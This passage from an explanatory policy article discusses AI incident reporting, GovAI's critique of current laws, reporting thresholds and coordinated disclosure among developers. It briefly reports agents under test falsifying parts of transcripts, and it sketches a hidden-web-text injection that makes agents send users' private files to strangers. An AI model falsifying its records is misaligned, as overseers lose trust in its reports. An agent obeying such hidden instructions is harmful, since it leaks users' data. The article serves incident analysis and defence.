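OpenAI says that the six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. A rise in published reports could mean either more misalignment or more willingness to disclose it. Readers would have some way to tell which if the company also published how many cases employees flag each quarter, how many go on each track and how many it decides not to disclose.

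OpenAI hopes its framework will lead to shared industry standards. It is also working on a way to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. For now, the company can change the process or ignore its own targets without breaking a law.

### Do the laws bring incidents to light?

GovAI argues that existing laws don't reliably ensure that companies report serious incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. Its main example is the Hugging Face intrusion, which California officials said didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

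The wording of SB 53 makes the officials' view understandable. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require physical injury, and nobody was injured. The damage was also far from catastrophic. The deception category fits best, because the agents falsified parts of some transcripts during a test of their hacking skills that wasn't designed to elicit deception. But that category also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did.

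OpenAI notified authorities in the EU. GovAI objects that EU law does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Anthropic could therefore learn about a weakness in OpenAI's test environment only from the press, or not at all.

GovAI also observes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves, although several jurisdictions have reporting laws. This is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case because authorities generally keep mandatory reports confidential. A developer could have reported an incident on time without the public hearing of it.

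GovAI wants to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The wiki and Hugging Face incidents both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing, so a law limited to products on the market could miss both. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would have helped the wiki's moderator and Hugging Face. Its other proposals include requiring developers to plan repairs and checking that they carry them out.

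### The case for narrow thresholds

A wider duty to report could easily produce more reports than an authority can read. If 300 companies each confirm 80 AI failures a month and must report all of them, the authority receives 24,000 reports a month. At half an hour each, reading them takes 12,000 hours, which would occupy 120 people with 100 hours a month each for reading. Serious reports could then wait weeks behind minor ones, such as complaints about opening hours.

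This is a good argument against reporting everything, but a weaker one against reporting near misses. If the law covered only failures that could plausibly have killed or seriously injured someone, and one failure in 40 qualified, the authority would receive 600 reports a month and need three people to handle them. The same rule would also apply to the pharmacist's lucky intervention and the hospital admission. Companies would disagree about what was plausible, so the authority would need to publish many examples.

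Companies also worry that a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. A broad duty to report may discourage them from looking for failures, since better monitors would find more failures that they have to report. GovAI proposes pilot schemes with legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The protection should cover the act of reporting and not the harm itself, or a careless company could escape responsibility for harm by reporting it.

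A voluntary channel may be better suited to less serious near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. A company might speak more freely to an agency that can't fine it. But the least careful companies can stay silent under a voluntary system, so it can't replace a duty to report the most dangerous failures.

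The third concern is that a report may reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. An authority that collected hundreds of working attacks would also attract hackers. These risks are mainly a reason to control who sees the details. SB 53, for example, exempts developers' incident reports from California's public-records law. A first report could also describe an attack's effect without including the prompt. The regulator would still know that the flaw existed and could ask when the developer expected to fix it.

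### When one flaw affects several developers

Reporting to an authority doesn't necessarily warn other companies whose models have the same flaw. In software security, researchers and companies deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which everyone affected learns of the flaw privately and agrees on when to make it public.

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent send its user's private files to a stranger. She tests agents from three companies, and all three do it. Coordinated disclosure would then work like this:

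1. She sends the method and her results to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center. A shared form like FLARE-AI's can help her find the right recipients.
2. The coordinator confirms the flaw, looks for other affected products and gives each company the same information and the same proposed publication date.
3. The companies repair their agents, and the coordinator tests the repairs with new wordings of the attack.
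4. Everyone publishes on the agreed date, unless criminals are already using the flaw and users need an earlier warning.

The publication date is often the hardest part to agree on. Suppose three companies need 5, 20 and 60 days to repair the flaw. If the fastest company publishes on day 5, attackers can use the method against the slowest company's customers for 55 days. If everyone waits until day 60, every company has time to repair the flaw first, but customers spend two months using agents they don't know are unsafe, and anyone who found the flaw independently can keep exploiting it. Publishing on day 30 leaves the slowest company exposed for 30 days but gives it a strong reason to work faster.

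The coordinator can reduce the harm by warning some deployers in confidence. A pharmacy chain, for example, can stop its agent from opening web pages until the developer has a fix. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so the coordinator should start with deployers whose agents handle the most sensitive data.

A company that won't reply shouldn't be able to delay warnings to everyone else. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. In certain circumstances, OpenAI may share information without the vendor's consent with CERTs (teams that handle security emergencies), with CISA and similar bodies in other countries, or with the public. OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product.

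Large AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have a private agreement to share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that the agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety, and that details of its use are unclear. The web-page attack might qualify as an exploitable flaw, but the methotrexate error probably wouldn't. A smaller developer outside the Forum wouldn't hear about either.

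Secrecy makes sense for the web-page attack, because publishing it helps attackers, but much less sense for the methotrexate error. A patient can get the wrong dose by asking an ordinary question, and each day of silence leaves more patients at risk. If the pharmacy chain finds that three companies' models give the same wrong dose, it should tell all three at once and warn the public the same day, without waiting for any of them to fix the error.
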